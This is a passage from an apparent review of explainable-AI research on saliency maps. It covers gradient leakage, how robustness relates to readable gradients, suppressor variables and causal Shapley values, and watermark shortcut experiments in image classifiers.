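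This shows that a better implicit model goes together with more readable gradients, but not that it causes them. The gradient penalty wasn't designed to model the data and still did better than score matching, so smoothness could be responsible for both the better model and the more readable gradients. The standard network's implicit model was also poor, since it gave noisy images a higher density than real ones. Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge they don't know why standard training should make the implicit model resemble the data at all.

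Their removal test is more damaging to the idea that a readable gradient explains a particular network. They set the pixels with the smallest gradients to the image's average value and measured how much accuracy remained. The score-matched and gradient-penalised networks kept the most accuracy. Their gradients also did best when Srinivas and Fleuret used each network's gradients to choose which pixels to remove for the standard network. They were better than the standard network's own gradients at identifying pixels it could do without. This is probably because any accurate classifier can do without pixels that carry little information about the class. If so, a map that reflects the data well can score higher on this test than one that correctly describes the network.

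Under the density interpretation, Simonyan and colleagues' class images are peaks of the implicit density, and removal tests that record the fall in the class score, such as Samek and colleagues', compare the densities of two images. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend that these tests measure probabilities or accuracy instead. They also advise avoiding score gradients or, failing that, using them only on networks trained with score matching or a gradient penalty.

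### Do the brightest pixels matter most?

People usually read a saliency map by assuming that pixels with larger gradients are more relevant to the prediction. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested this assumption in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* They made two copies of each image, one keeping only the pixels with the largest gradients and the other keeping the same number of pixels with the smallest gradients, and set all other pixels to zero. They then trained new networks on each set of copies and subtracted the accuracy for the smallest-gradient copies from the accuracy for the largest-gradient copies. A positive difference supports the assumption, and a random ranking of pixels should give an average difference of zero.

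The result was positive for small fully connected networks on photographs of house numbers, and no better than random on Fashion MNIST. For deeper convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative whenever fewer than about 40% of the pixels remained, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest.

Networks trained to resist adversarial examples did much better. In adversarial training, an algorithm alters each training image slightly to raise the loss as much as possible, and the network learns from the altered images. With 20% of the pixels kept, the differences were about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points for three standard convolutional networks, and about 15 after adversarial training.

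A term shared by the scores can't fully explain the failures, because Shah and colleagues found the same pattern with gradients of the loss, which such a term doesn't affect. But the test measures how useful pixels are to a newly trained network, which may not use the same features as the original, a weakness that Srinivas and Fleuret's removal results suggest. Shah and colleagues recognised this and built a data set for which they knew the answer.

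### Digits that leak into an empty block

Each image in BlockMNIST has two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, contains the same square pattern of lines in every image. Networks classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, and blanking out the null block changed almost none of their predictions.

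The gradients of standard networks nevertheless highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues suspected that features of the digits were leaking into the null block because other images had their digit there. To test this, they made a second version of the data, BlockMNIST-Top, in which the digit was always on top. The gradients of networks trained on it highlighted only the digit. The accuracy of these networks fell to about 55% on images with the digit at the bottom, which confirms that the networks had learned to use only the top block.

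Switching to another method didn't help. Integrated gradients, relevance propagation, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion all highlighted the null block of standard networks too.

A simpler data set shows why leakage happens. Each input has ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 or −1, which gives the class, and the other nine are zero. A classifier can add up the first five numbers and take the sign. For an input that starts with 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, the score is 1. The gradient is 1 at each of the first five positions, though only the first contains any signal, and zero at the last five.

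Shah and colleagues proved a similar result for extremely wide networks with one hidden layer. At least one of the networks that separate the classes by the largest possible margin has a gradient that is equally large in every block that could contain the signal and zero in the blocks that never do. In experiments on the ten-number data, standard networks with 10,000 hidden units showed the same pattern, while the gradients of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the position that held the signal.

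An example shows why adversarial training makes this difference. Suppose an attacker may change each number by up to 0.35. Lowering the first five numbers by that amount changes the sum from 1 to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75, so the simple classifier gets the class wrong. A second classifier withstands this attack by ignoring any number between −0.5 and 0.5 and counting only the excess beyond those limits. After the attack, the first number is 0.65 and contributes 0.15, the other four contribute nothing, and the second classifier still gets the class right. Its gradient at the original input is 1 at the first position and zero everywhere else.

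Both gradients are accurate. In the first classifier, a small change at any of the five positions changes the score, and in the second it doesn't. Leakage is therefore evidence against using gradients to locate the signal in a particular image, but not against the claim that gradients show the function. Shah and colleagues grant that it seems natural in hindsight for a gradient to show what would happen if part of a digit appeared in the null block. They worry that a reader will think the network relied on the highlighted null block.

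Later papers treat leakage as a fault in the network, which makes sense if the maps describe the network correctly. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) measured leakage with integrated gradients and found that a fast form of adversarial training removes only part of it. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) found substantial leakage even in a standard network with 99.17% accuracy. Editing the network using a single cleaned image reduced the leakage markedly.

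### Robustness and resemblance to the image

Adversarially trained networks had already attracted attention because their gradients look like the objects in the photographs. Zheng and colleagues describe the two main explanations as alignment with the image and alignment with the image manifold.

Etmann and colleagues proposed the first. They defined a classifier's robustness at an image as the distance to the nearest image that it classifies differently. For a linear classifier with weights w and no bias, this distance is

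ρ(x) = |w·x| / |w| = |x| × |cos δ|

where δ is the angle between the image and the weights. The classifier is most robust at an image when its weights point in the same direction as the image, or in exactly the opposite one. Since the weights are also the gradient, a robust gradient has to resemble the image.

Real networks follow this rule only on average. Etmann and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different penalties on the gradient of the loss. The median alignment between gradient and image rose with the median robustness, but within each network, alignment and robustness showed no visible relation across individual images. On MNIST the relation held for individual images, but the median alignment stopped rising in the most robust networks. Alignment also depends on how the pixels are coded. In Kindermans and colleagues' shift test, the gradient stays the same while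 the image vector changes, so the angle between them changes.

Robustness can also conflict with cancelling a distractor. In the earlier two-input example, the first input is y + e and the second is e alone, where y has variance 1 and e has variance 4. The table compares three weight vectors, with the distance measured at the input (2.5, 2).

| Direction of the weights | Distance to the boundary | Correlation of the output with y |
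|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| (2, −1) | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| (1, 0) | 2.50 | 0.45 |

The filter that cancels the distractor perfectly is almost perpendicular to the input, so a small change can reverse its decision. A penalty on large weights, the linear equivalent of a penalty on large gradients, moves the best solution down the table. The weights get closer to the pattern, (1, 0), and would make a better picture of the signal, but this is because the model cancels less of the distractor, which also makes it less accurate. The weights explain this new model rather than the original one.

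### Robustness off the data manifold

The second explanation assumes that photographs occupy only a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. Changing a dog's pose moves the image along the surface, while adding random static moves it away. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, proved that for very small amounts of noise, a network is insensitive to changes away from the surface exactly to the extent that its gradient lies along the surface. For example, in two dimensions, if the surface runs in the first direction and the gradient is (3, 1), the second direction accounts for a tenth of the squared gradient (1/(9 + 1)) and a tenth of the average squared change in the network's output that small random noise causes.

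This theorem restates the question more than it answers it, because one still has to explain why robust training reduces one kind of sensitivity more than the other. The training methods treat all directions alike. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the classification task does not. A penalty on the squared gradient splits into two parts:

|∇f|² = |∇f along the manifold|² + |∇f away from it|²

A network needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell the classes apart, so reducing that sensitivity makes its predictions worse. It can reduce its sensitivity off the manifold without making its predictions on real photographs any worse.

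Their experiments on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. They trained networks with a gradient penalty, random noise or adversarial examples, and estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them. As they made the robust training stronger, sensitivity away from the manifold fell first, while sensitivity along it stayed roughly constant. With even stronger training, sensitivity along the manifold fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply. The gradients looked most natural at intermediate training strengths.

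To measure how natural a gradient looked, researchers compared it with the gradient of the log density of the images in a class, which they took from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. That density includes whatever all photographs have in common, so a close match shows that the gradient reflects the statistics of photographs, but not that it isolates what separates a cat from a dog.

Srinivas and colleagues argue that robust gradients do isolate the signal. They divide each image's pixels into a signal and a distractor, which is independent of the class, and state that an ideal classifier's gradient is non-zero only on the signal. This seems to require the further assumption that the distractor doesn't help to interpret the other pixels. In the two-input example, the second input is independent of y and would count as the distractor, yet the ideal classifier subtracts it and so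 has a non-zero gradient there. In support, they argue that a linear model gives zero weight to any input uncorrelated with the label, but this fails for the same reason.

Srinivas and colleagues also tested the claim on MNIST digits with an added letter A as the distractor. A standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the gap was larger in an adversarially trained network. That supports the claim for a distractor that the network can ignore. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training produces these effects in deep networks.

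Researchers now use readable gradients, but have also linked them to leaks of private training data. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) studies networks whose output can't change faster than their input. When these networks are trained with a suitable loss, their gradients point towards the nearest real example of another class, much as Baehrens and colleagues' Parzen vectors pointed towards a local average of the other classes. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained networks to find realistic changes that would alter a classifier's decision. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), however, links robustness to greater leakage in attacks that reconstruct private training images, and reports that the gradients used in these attacks generally show more recognisable structure in more robust models.

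A robust network can have readable gradients even when its classes match natural images poorly. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the main directions of variation in the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with those in natural images. The directions agreed no better than chance in standard networks, and only slightly better than chance in the most robust ones. The robust networks' gradients can still be readable because a gradient describes the function very close to one photograph, while most of the inputs that a network would classify as a dog are far from any photograph.

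## 2022 to 2026: suppressor variables and whether a highlighted input must be informative

In 2013, Haufe and colleagues warned brain researchers that even the best model can give a large weight to an input that carries no signal. Some of that group later turned the warning into a general requirement that a method mark an input as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. Most popular methods don't meet this requirement, but whether that is a fault depends on what the resulting map is for.

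### The statistical association requirement

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, stated the requirement as a one-way implication:

X_j is important ⇒ X_j and Y are not independent

Here X_j is a single input and Y is the outcome the model predicts. Two quantities are independent if knowing one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. The implication holds in only one direction because a model may ignore an informative input. Anyone with the data can test for an association without looking at the model.

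Their medical example is a marker whose normal level differs between the sexes. Suppose it is normally 10 in women and 14 in men, and a disease that is equally common in both raises it by 3. A reading of 13 then points to the disease in a woman but not in a man. A good model therefore uses the patient's sex, although sex alone doesn't predict who is ill. This makes sex a suppressor variable. A doctor who sees it highlighted may wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of disease or, knowing that it doesn't, reject a good model. In photographs, lighting or weather could play the same role, as Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Explainable AI needs formalization*.

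### Which methods mark suppressors

Wilming and colleagues tested the methods on artificial images of 8 by 8 pixels. As in the 2013 simulation, the signal was in the two left corners and a distractor in the two upper ones. They generated 100 data sets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. They scored each map by the probability that its absolute value was larger at a pixel with signal than at a pixel without, so a random map would score 0.5 on average.

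When the signal was strongest, the pattern, PatternNet and PatternAttribution scored almost perfectly. Relevance propagation and deep Taylor decomposition did moderately well, and so did SHAP, which estimates an input's average effect on the prediction over many combinations of the other inputs. LIME levelled off at about 0.6, as did two methods that shuffle one input's values and measure how much worse the predictions get. The shuffling methods and relevance propagation gave much more importance to the upper right corner, which contained only the distractor, than to the lower left corner, which contained only the signal.

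The pattern methods succeed partly because the correct pixels in these data are those that covary with the class, and a pattern estimates that covariance. The benchmark therefore shows which methods meet the requirement that highlighted pixels covary with the class, but not that the requirement is right. Wilming and colleagues also noticed that PatternNet's maps for single images closely matched its average map and barely resembled the images. This is unavoidable for a linear model, because the pattern is the same for every image.

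In 2023, Wilming and colleagues replaced the simulation with exact formulas for a case with two inputs. The first input is the class (1 or −1) plus noise, and the second is only noise. If the noise in both has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the formulas give these values for the best linear classifier:

| Measure of importance | Informative input | Suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.78 | −0.62 |
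| Rise in squared error when the input is missing | 1.12 | 0.39 |
| Rise in squared error after shuffling the input | 2.34 | 0.78 |
| Covariance with the output, as in the pattern | 1.06 | 0 |

Haufe and colleagues add LIME, integrated gradients and relevance propagation to the list of methods that mark suppressors. The list also includes counterfactual explanations, which identify a change to the input that would alter the decision.

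### The call for formal definitions

The 2024 paper by Haufe and colleagues argues that these results undermine most reasons for wanting explanations. A radiologist can't reject a model for highlighting healthy tissue, since the model may use that tissue to cancel interference. A geneticist can't treat a highlighted gene as a candidate cause of disease. A bank customer who changes a highlighted input may alter the model's output without becoming more likely to repay a loan.

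Haufe and colleagues blame the order in which researchers work. LIME, for example, was introduced without a definition of which features would be correct to highlight, so importance came to mean whatever the algorithm computed. They want researchers to first ask users what they need to know, then turn that into a formal problem, and only then design a method and check it by proof and on data with known answers. The association requirement is one such formal condition, which they consider necessary but not sufficient.

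Haufe and colleagues also deny that a model is easy to interpret just because it is simple. Suppose the first input is X₁ = Y − X₂, where X₂ is independent of the outcome Y. The best model adds the two inputs, because X₁ + X₂ = Y. If Y is 5 and X₂ is 2, then X₁ is 3 and the output is 5. If X₂ rises to 4 in the real world, X₁ falls to 1 and the output is still 5. The output is independent of X₂, even though X₂ has a weight of 1. If the two inputs were independent of each other, the same weights would mean that the model adds two separate pieces of evidence. Haufe and colleagues therefore question what it means to say that a model "uses" an input.

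### The case for marking suppressors

The same example also supports the opposite view. Changing X₂ from 2 to 4 while X₁ stays at 3 raises the output from 5 to 7. The model computes X₁ + X₂ regardless of where the numbers come from, so a map that gives X₂ no importance misdescribes the function. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* makes this a formal condition: if an input differs from a baseline in only one feature and the predictions differ, that feature must receive some importance.

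A map that leaves out a suppressor can also hide a weakness in the model. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature salience* that a model can fail when the distribution of any variable it uses changes, including a suppressor. In the marker example, a new laboratory test might give men and women the same normal level. A model that still corrected for sex would then make mistakes, and a map that omitted sex would not show why.

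Supporters of the requirement accept part of this. Wilming and colleagues grant that finding the inputs that strongly influence the output may help with debugging. Haufe and colleagues mention developers who want to remove unused inputs and therefore need to know every input the model uses, including suppressors.

The requirement can also be too strict, because it considers one input at a time. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) give the example of an outcome that is the product of two coin flips, with heads as 1 and tails as −1, so it is 1 when the coins match and −1 when they don't. Neither coin alone helps predict the outcome, but together they determine it. A method that met the requirement therefore couldn't highlight either coin.

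Photographs can have the same property. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that when objects of every class can appear in the same places, each pixel may have a similar distribution in all classes. The information is then in the relations between pixels. A pixel that falls on a cat's ear in one photograph may have the same average brightness in cat photographs as in dog photographs. In photographs, which saliency maps were invented for, the requirement that a highlighted input be informative therefore makes more sense for larger features, such as ears, than for pixels.

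### What causal analysis adds

Weichwald and colleagues had worked out in 2015 what one can infer by asking two questions about each channel of a brain recording. An encoding model shows whether the channel varies with the stimulus. A decoding model shows whether the channel helps to identify the stimulus when all the other channels are known. If the experimenter chooses the stimuli at random, the answers support these conclusions:

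| Varies with the stimulus | Helps when the other channels are known | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An effect of the stimulus |
| Yes | No | Only an indirect effect |
| No | Yes | Not an effect, but provides context |
| No | No | Neither |

The rules assume that no two causal influences cancel so exactly that an association disappears, and that the researchers have enough data to detect every association.

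A decoding model alone answers only the second question, and neither a yes nor a no shows whether the stimulus affects the channel. This supports Haufe and colleagues' complaint that weights are ambiguous without information about the data. But the table also shows that a method that hid suppressors would lose causal information, because a channel that provides context must influence another channel or share a cause with one. Weichwald and colleagues cite a study that used such a channel to conclude that fast brain waves, called gamma oscillations, influence a rhythm in the areas that control movement. The conclusion holds only if the researchers observed all the causally relevant features.

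If brain activity comes before a person's response, the first row of the table becomes inconclusive, and the second rules out only a direct cause. A channel in the third row then does not cause the response, though it still provides context.

### Breakfast and diabetes

Martin and Haufe describe suppression as a form of collider bias. A collider is a variable with two causes, and once its value is known, the causes become associated even if they were independent before. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading is

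G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise

where C is the amount of carbohydrate eaten and Y is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for the others. The two causes of the reading are independent, and 15% of patients have diabetes.

For a reading of 125, the probability of diabetes is about 7% when the patient's carbohydrate intake is unknown. It rises to 96% if the intake was 20, because such a small breakfast can't explain the reading, and falls below 0.01% if the intake was 100, because the breakfast then explains the reading completely.

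A Shapley value averages how much the prediction changes when one input is added to each possible set of the others. With two inputs, breakfast's value is the average of the change when it is added alone, which is zero, and the change when it is added to the glucose reading, which is negative for a large breakfast. A large breakfast therefore gets a negative value, as if it protected against diabetes.

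Martin and Haufe's alternative, the cc-Shapley value, is calculated as though someone had set the other inputs by hand. A glucose reading set by hand no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast provides no information about the disease and gets zero. Knowing about breakfast still makes the real reading easier to interpret, but this benefit is counted in glucose's value. Martin and Haufe prove that any input gets zero if the causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which, implies that the input is independent of the outcome.

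They also generated 3,000 random linear causal models with eight inputs each, and measured how the importance of one input changed when they took a second into account. When the second input was almost purely a collider, observing it usually changed the first input's importance a great deal, while setting its value directly left that importance unchanged. In real measurements of eight proteins, the protein PKC had a slightly positive relevance on its own. Its relevance became mixed or even negative with ordinary Shapley values, but stayed slightly positive with cc-Shapley values.

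The method needs a causal graph, which researchers often don't have. It is also slow. With eight inputs, each has 128 possible sets of other inputs, and each set requires two fitted models. The method also assumes that every input keeps the same meaning throughout the data, which is a problem for images because a given pixel may show an ear in one photograph and grass in the next. cc-Shapley values explain how the inputs relate to the real outcome, so they don't show how a particular trained network computes its output.

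### Removing correlations before training

Suppressors help a model only because they are correlated with other inputs, so removing the correlations before training is one possible remedy. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tested five transformations that remove them at least partly. Most are forms of whitening, which replaces the inputs with uncorrelated combinations of equal variance.

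Their images were again 8 by 8 pixels and contained tetrominoes, shapes made of four blocks, on a background of smoothed noise in which neighbouring pixels were correlated. In most of the tasks, a classifier had to distinguish a T from an L. Clark and colleagues applied 16 explanation methods to three kinds of classifier and measured what share of the highest-ranked pixels belonged to the shapes. Correlated backgrounds lowered this share. Three of the transformations brought the share, averaged over all methods and tasks, almost back to its level with uncorrelated noise, but individual methods did not improve consistently.

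In the theoretical case with two inputs, only partial regression removed the suppressor from the best classifier, yet it was one of the two least effective transformations on the images. Partial regression replaces each input with what is left after predicting it from the others. In the earlier two-input example, where y has a variance of 1 and e a variance of 4, the first input, y + e, becomes y, so the best model needs only that input. But the second input, e, which had no signal, becomes 0.2e − 0.8y and now contains some.

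A highlighted pixel in a transformed image therefore no longer represents only the original pixel. The classifier is also newly trained on the transformed images, so its map can't explain a model already in use. Clark and colleagues conclude that whitening is not a general way to prevent maps from highlighting suppressors.

One of their tasks also shows how testing pixels one at a time can miss informative ones. Both shapes appear in every image, either added to the background or subtracted from it, and the class depends on whether the two have the same sign. If the shapes don't overlap, a pixel inside one of them is equally likely to be raised or lowered in either class, so on its own it has no association with the class. The benchmark still rightly counts it as a correct pixel to highlight.

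### Watermarks on cats and dogs

The debate about suppressors rests on the assumption that a map depends mainly on what the network learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested this with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, some with a translucent watermark. In the confounded setting, the watermark was on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. In the balanced setting it was on half of each, and in the third none of the training photographs had it. The table shows the probability that a network ranked a dog above a cat, averaged over 25 training runs.

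| Training images | Confounded test | Balanced test | Test without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the first row performed worse when the watermark no longer indicated the class, which shows that they had learned to use it as a shortcut. If maps reveal shortcuts, these networks' maps should give the watermark much more importance than the other networks' maps do.

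Clark and colleagues made maps for every test photograph with and without the watermark. They used the deconvnet, integrated gradients, a related method called Gradient SHAP and two versions of relevance propagation. Without the watermark, the area it would have covered received about average importance. With it, the same area received about twice the average, regardless of which images the network was trained on. The presence of the watermark explained 45 to 67% of the variation in this measure, depending on the method. In a comparison of only the confounded and balanced settings, the choice of setting explained 2 to 3%. An edge detector also marked the watermark. They conclude that visual salience matters far more than whether a feature is informative.

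This is strong evidence against using these maps to find shortcuts, because someone looking at one could hardly tell a shortcut from a harmless watermark. It is weaker evidence that the maps don't reflect the learned function. Networks trained without watermarks scored 0.87 instead of 0.90 in the balanced test when watermarks appeared, so the watermark did affect their outputs. Networks from the balanced setting may have learned to cancel it. Clark and colleagues also used absolute values, which hide whether the watermark counted for or against a class.

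They repeated the experiment with inverted colour coding, so that large numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones. Networks trained on these images performed about as well as before. But with Gradient SHAP and one version of relevance propagation, adding the watermark now lowered the importance assigned to its area. With the deconvnet and the other version of relevance propagation, adding it still raised that importance. The reversal fits Kindermans and colleagues' earlier finding that changing only the numbers that stand for black and white can shift importance from one pixel to another.

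A second experiment used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and changed the brightness of whole images. All the methods except the deconvnet gave more importance to lightness in brighter images, whether or not brightness had been related to the class during training. Clark and colleagues used one standard type of network and each method's default settings, and did not test the plain gradient or guided backpropagation.

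### Who needs which answer

Much of the conflict disappears once it is clear what someone wants to know.

| Question | What the answer requires | Should a suppressor appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Which faulty sensor would spoil the predictions? | The function | Yes |
| Which inputs could a developer drop? | The function | Yes |
| Which brain regions differ in people with a disorder? | The signal | No |
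| Does a hiring model treat applicants differently because of their sex? | The function and the data | Yes, together with its role |
| Which treatment would make a patient healthier? | The causes of the outcome | No |

Giubergia, Mascheretti and colleagues (2026), in *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity*, trained classifiers to distinguish children with dyslexia from typical readers, using the strength of connections between brain regions in scans of 77 children and adolescents. Accuracy ranged from 65 to 78%. Before interpreting the results, they converted the weights into patterns with the 2013 formula, because the weights "do not have a direct neurophysiological interpretation". But they had already restricted the classifiers to connections that individually differed between the groups. That step excludes most pure suppressors, so the conversion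 mainly affected the size and sign of each connection's contribution.

An auditor's needs are harder to agree on. Haufe and colleagues argue that even checking a model requires more than knowing its function. If a hiring model gives weight to sex, it may be exploiting a link between sex and past performance ratings, or it may be correcting a test score for an irrelevant difference between the sexes. In the second case, removing sex from the model could make its decisions less fair. The weight is the same in both cases, so a regulator also needs to examine the data.

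Someone who defends marking suppressors can accept all of this and still object to leaving sex off the map. A regulator might change only the sex on an application and see the decision change, even though the map gave sex no importance. The defender would add information about the data instead of hiding part of the function.

The two sides also disagree about which changes to an input matter. Wilming and colleagues argue that correlated inputs can't vary separately in normal use, so changing one at a time gives limited insight into the model's normal behaviour. This is a good objection when the data stay the same, but it is less convincing when a sensor fails or a model moves to a new hospital, because the old correlations may no longer hold.

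Wilming and colleagues consider it hard to estimate how often suppressors mislead people in practice, and they expect the frequency to differ considerably between fields. They recommend that researchers first run simulations that use realistic data from their own field and have a known correct answer.
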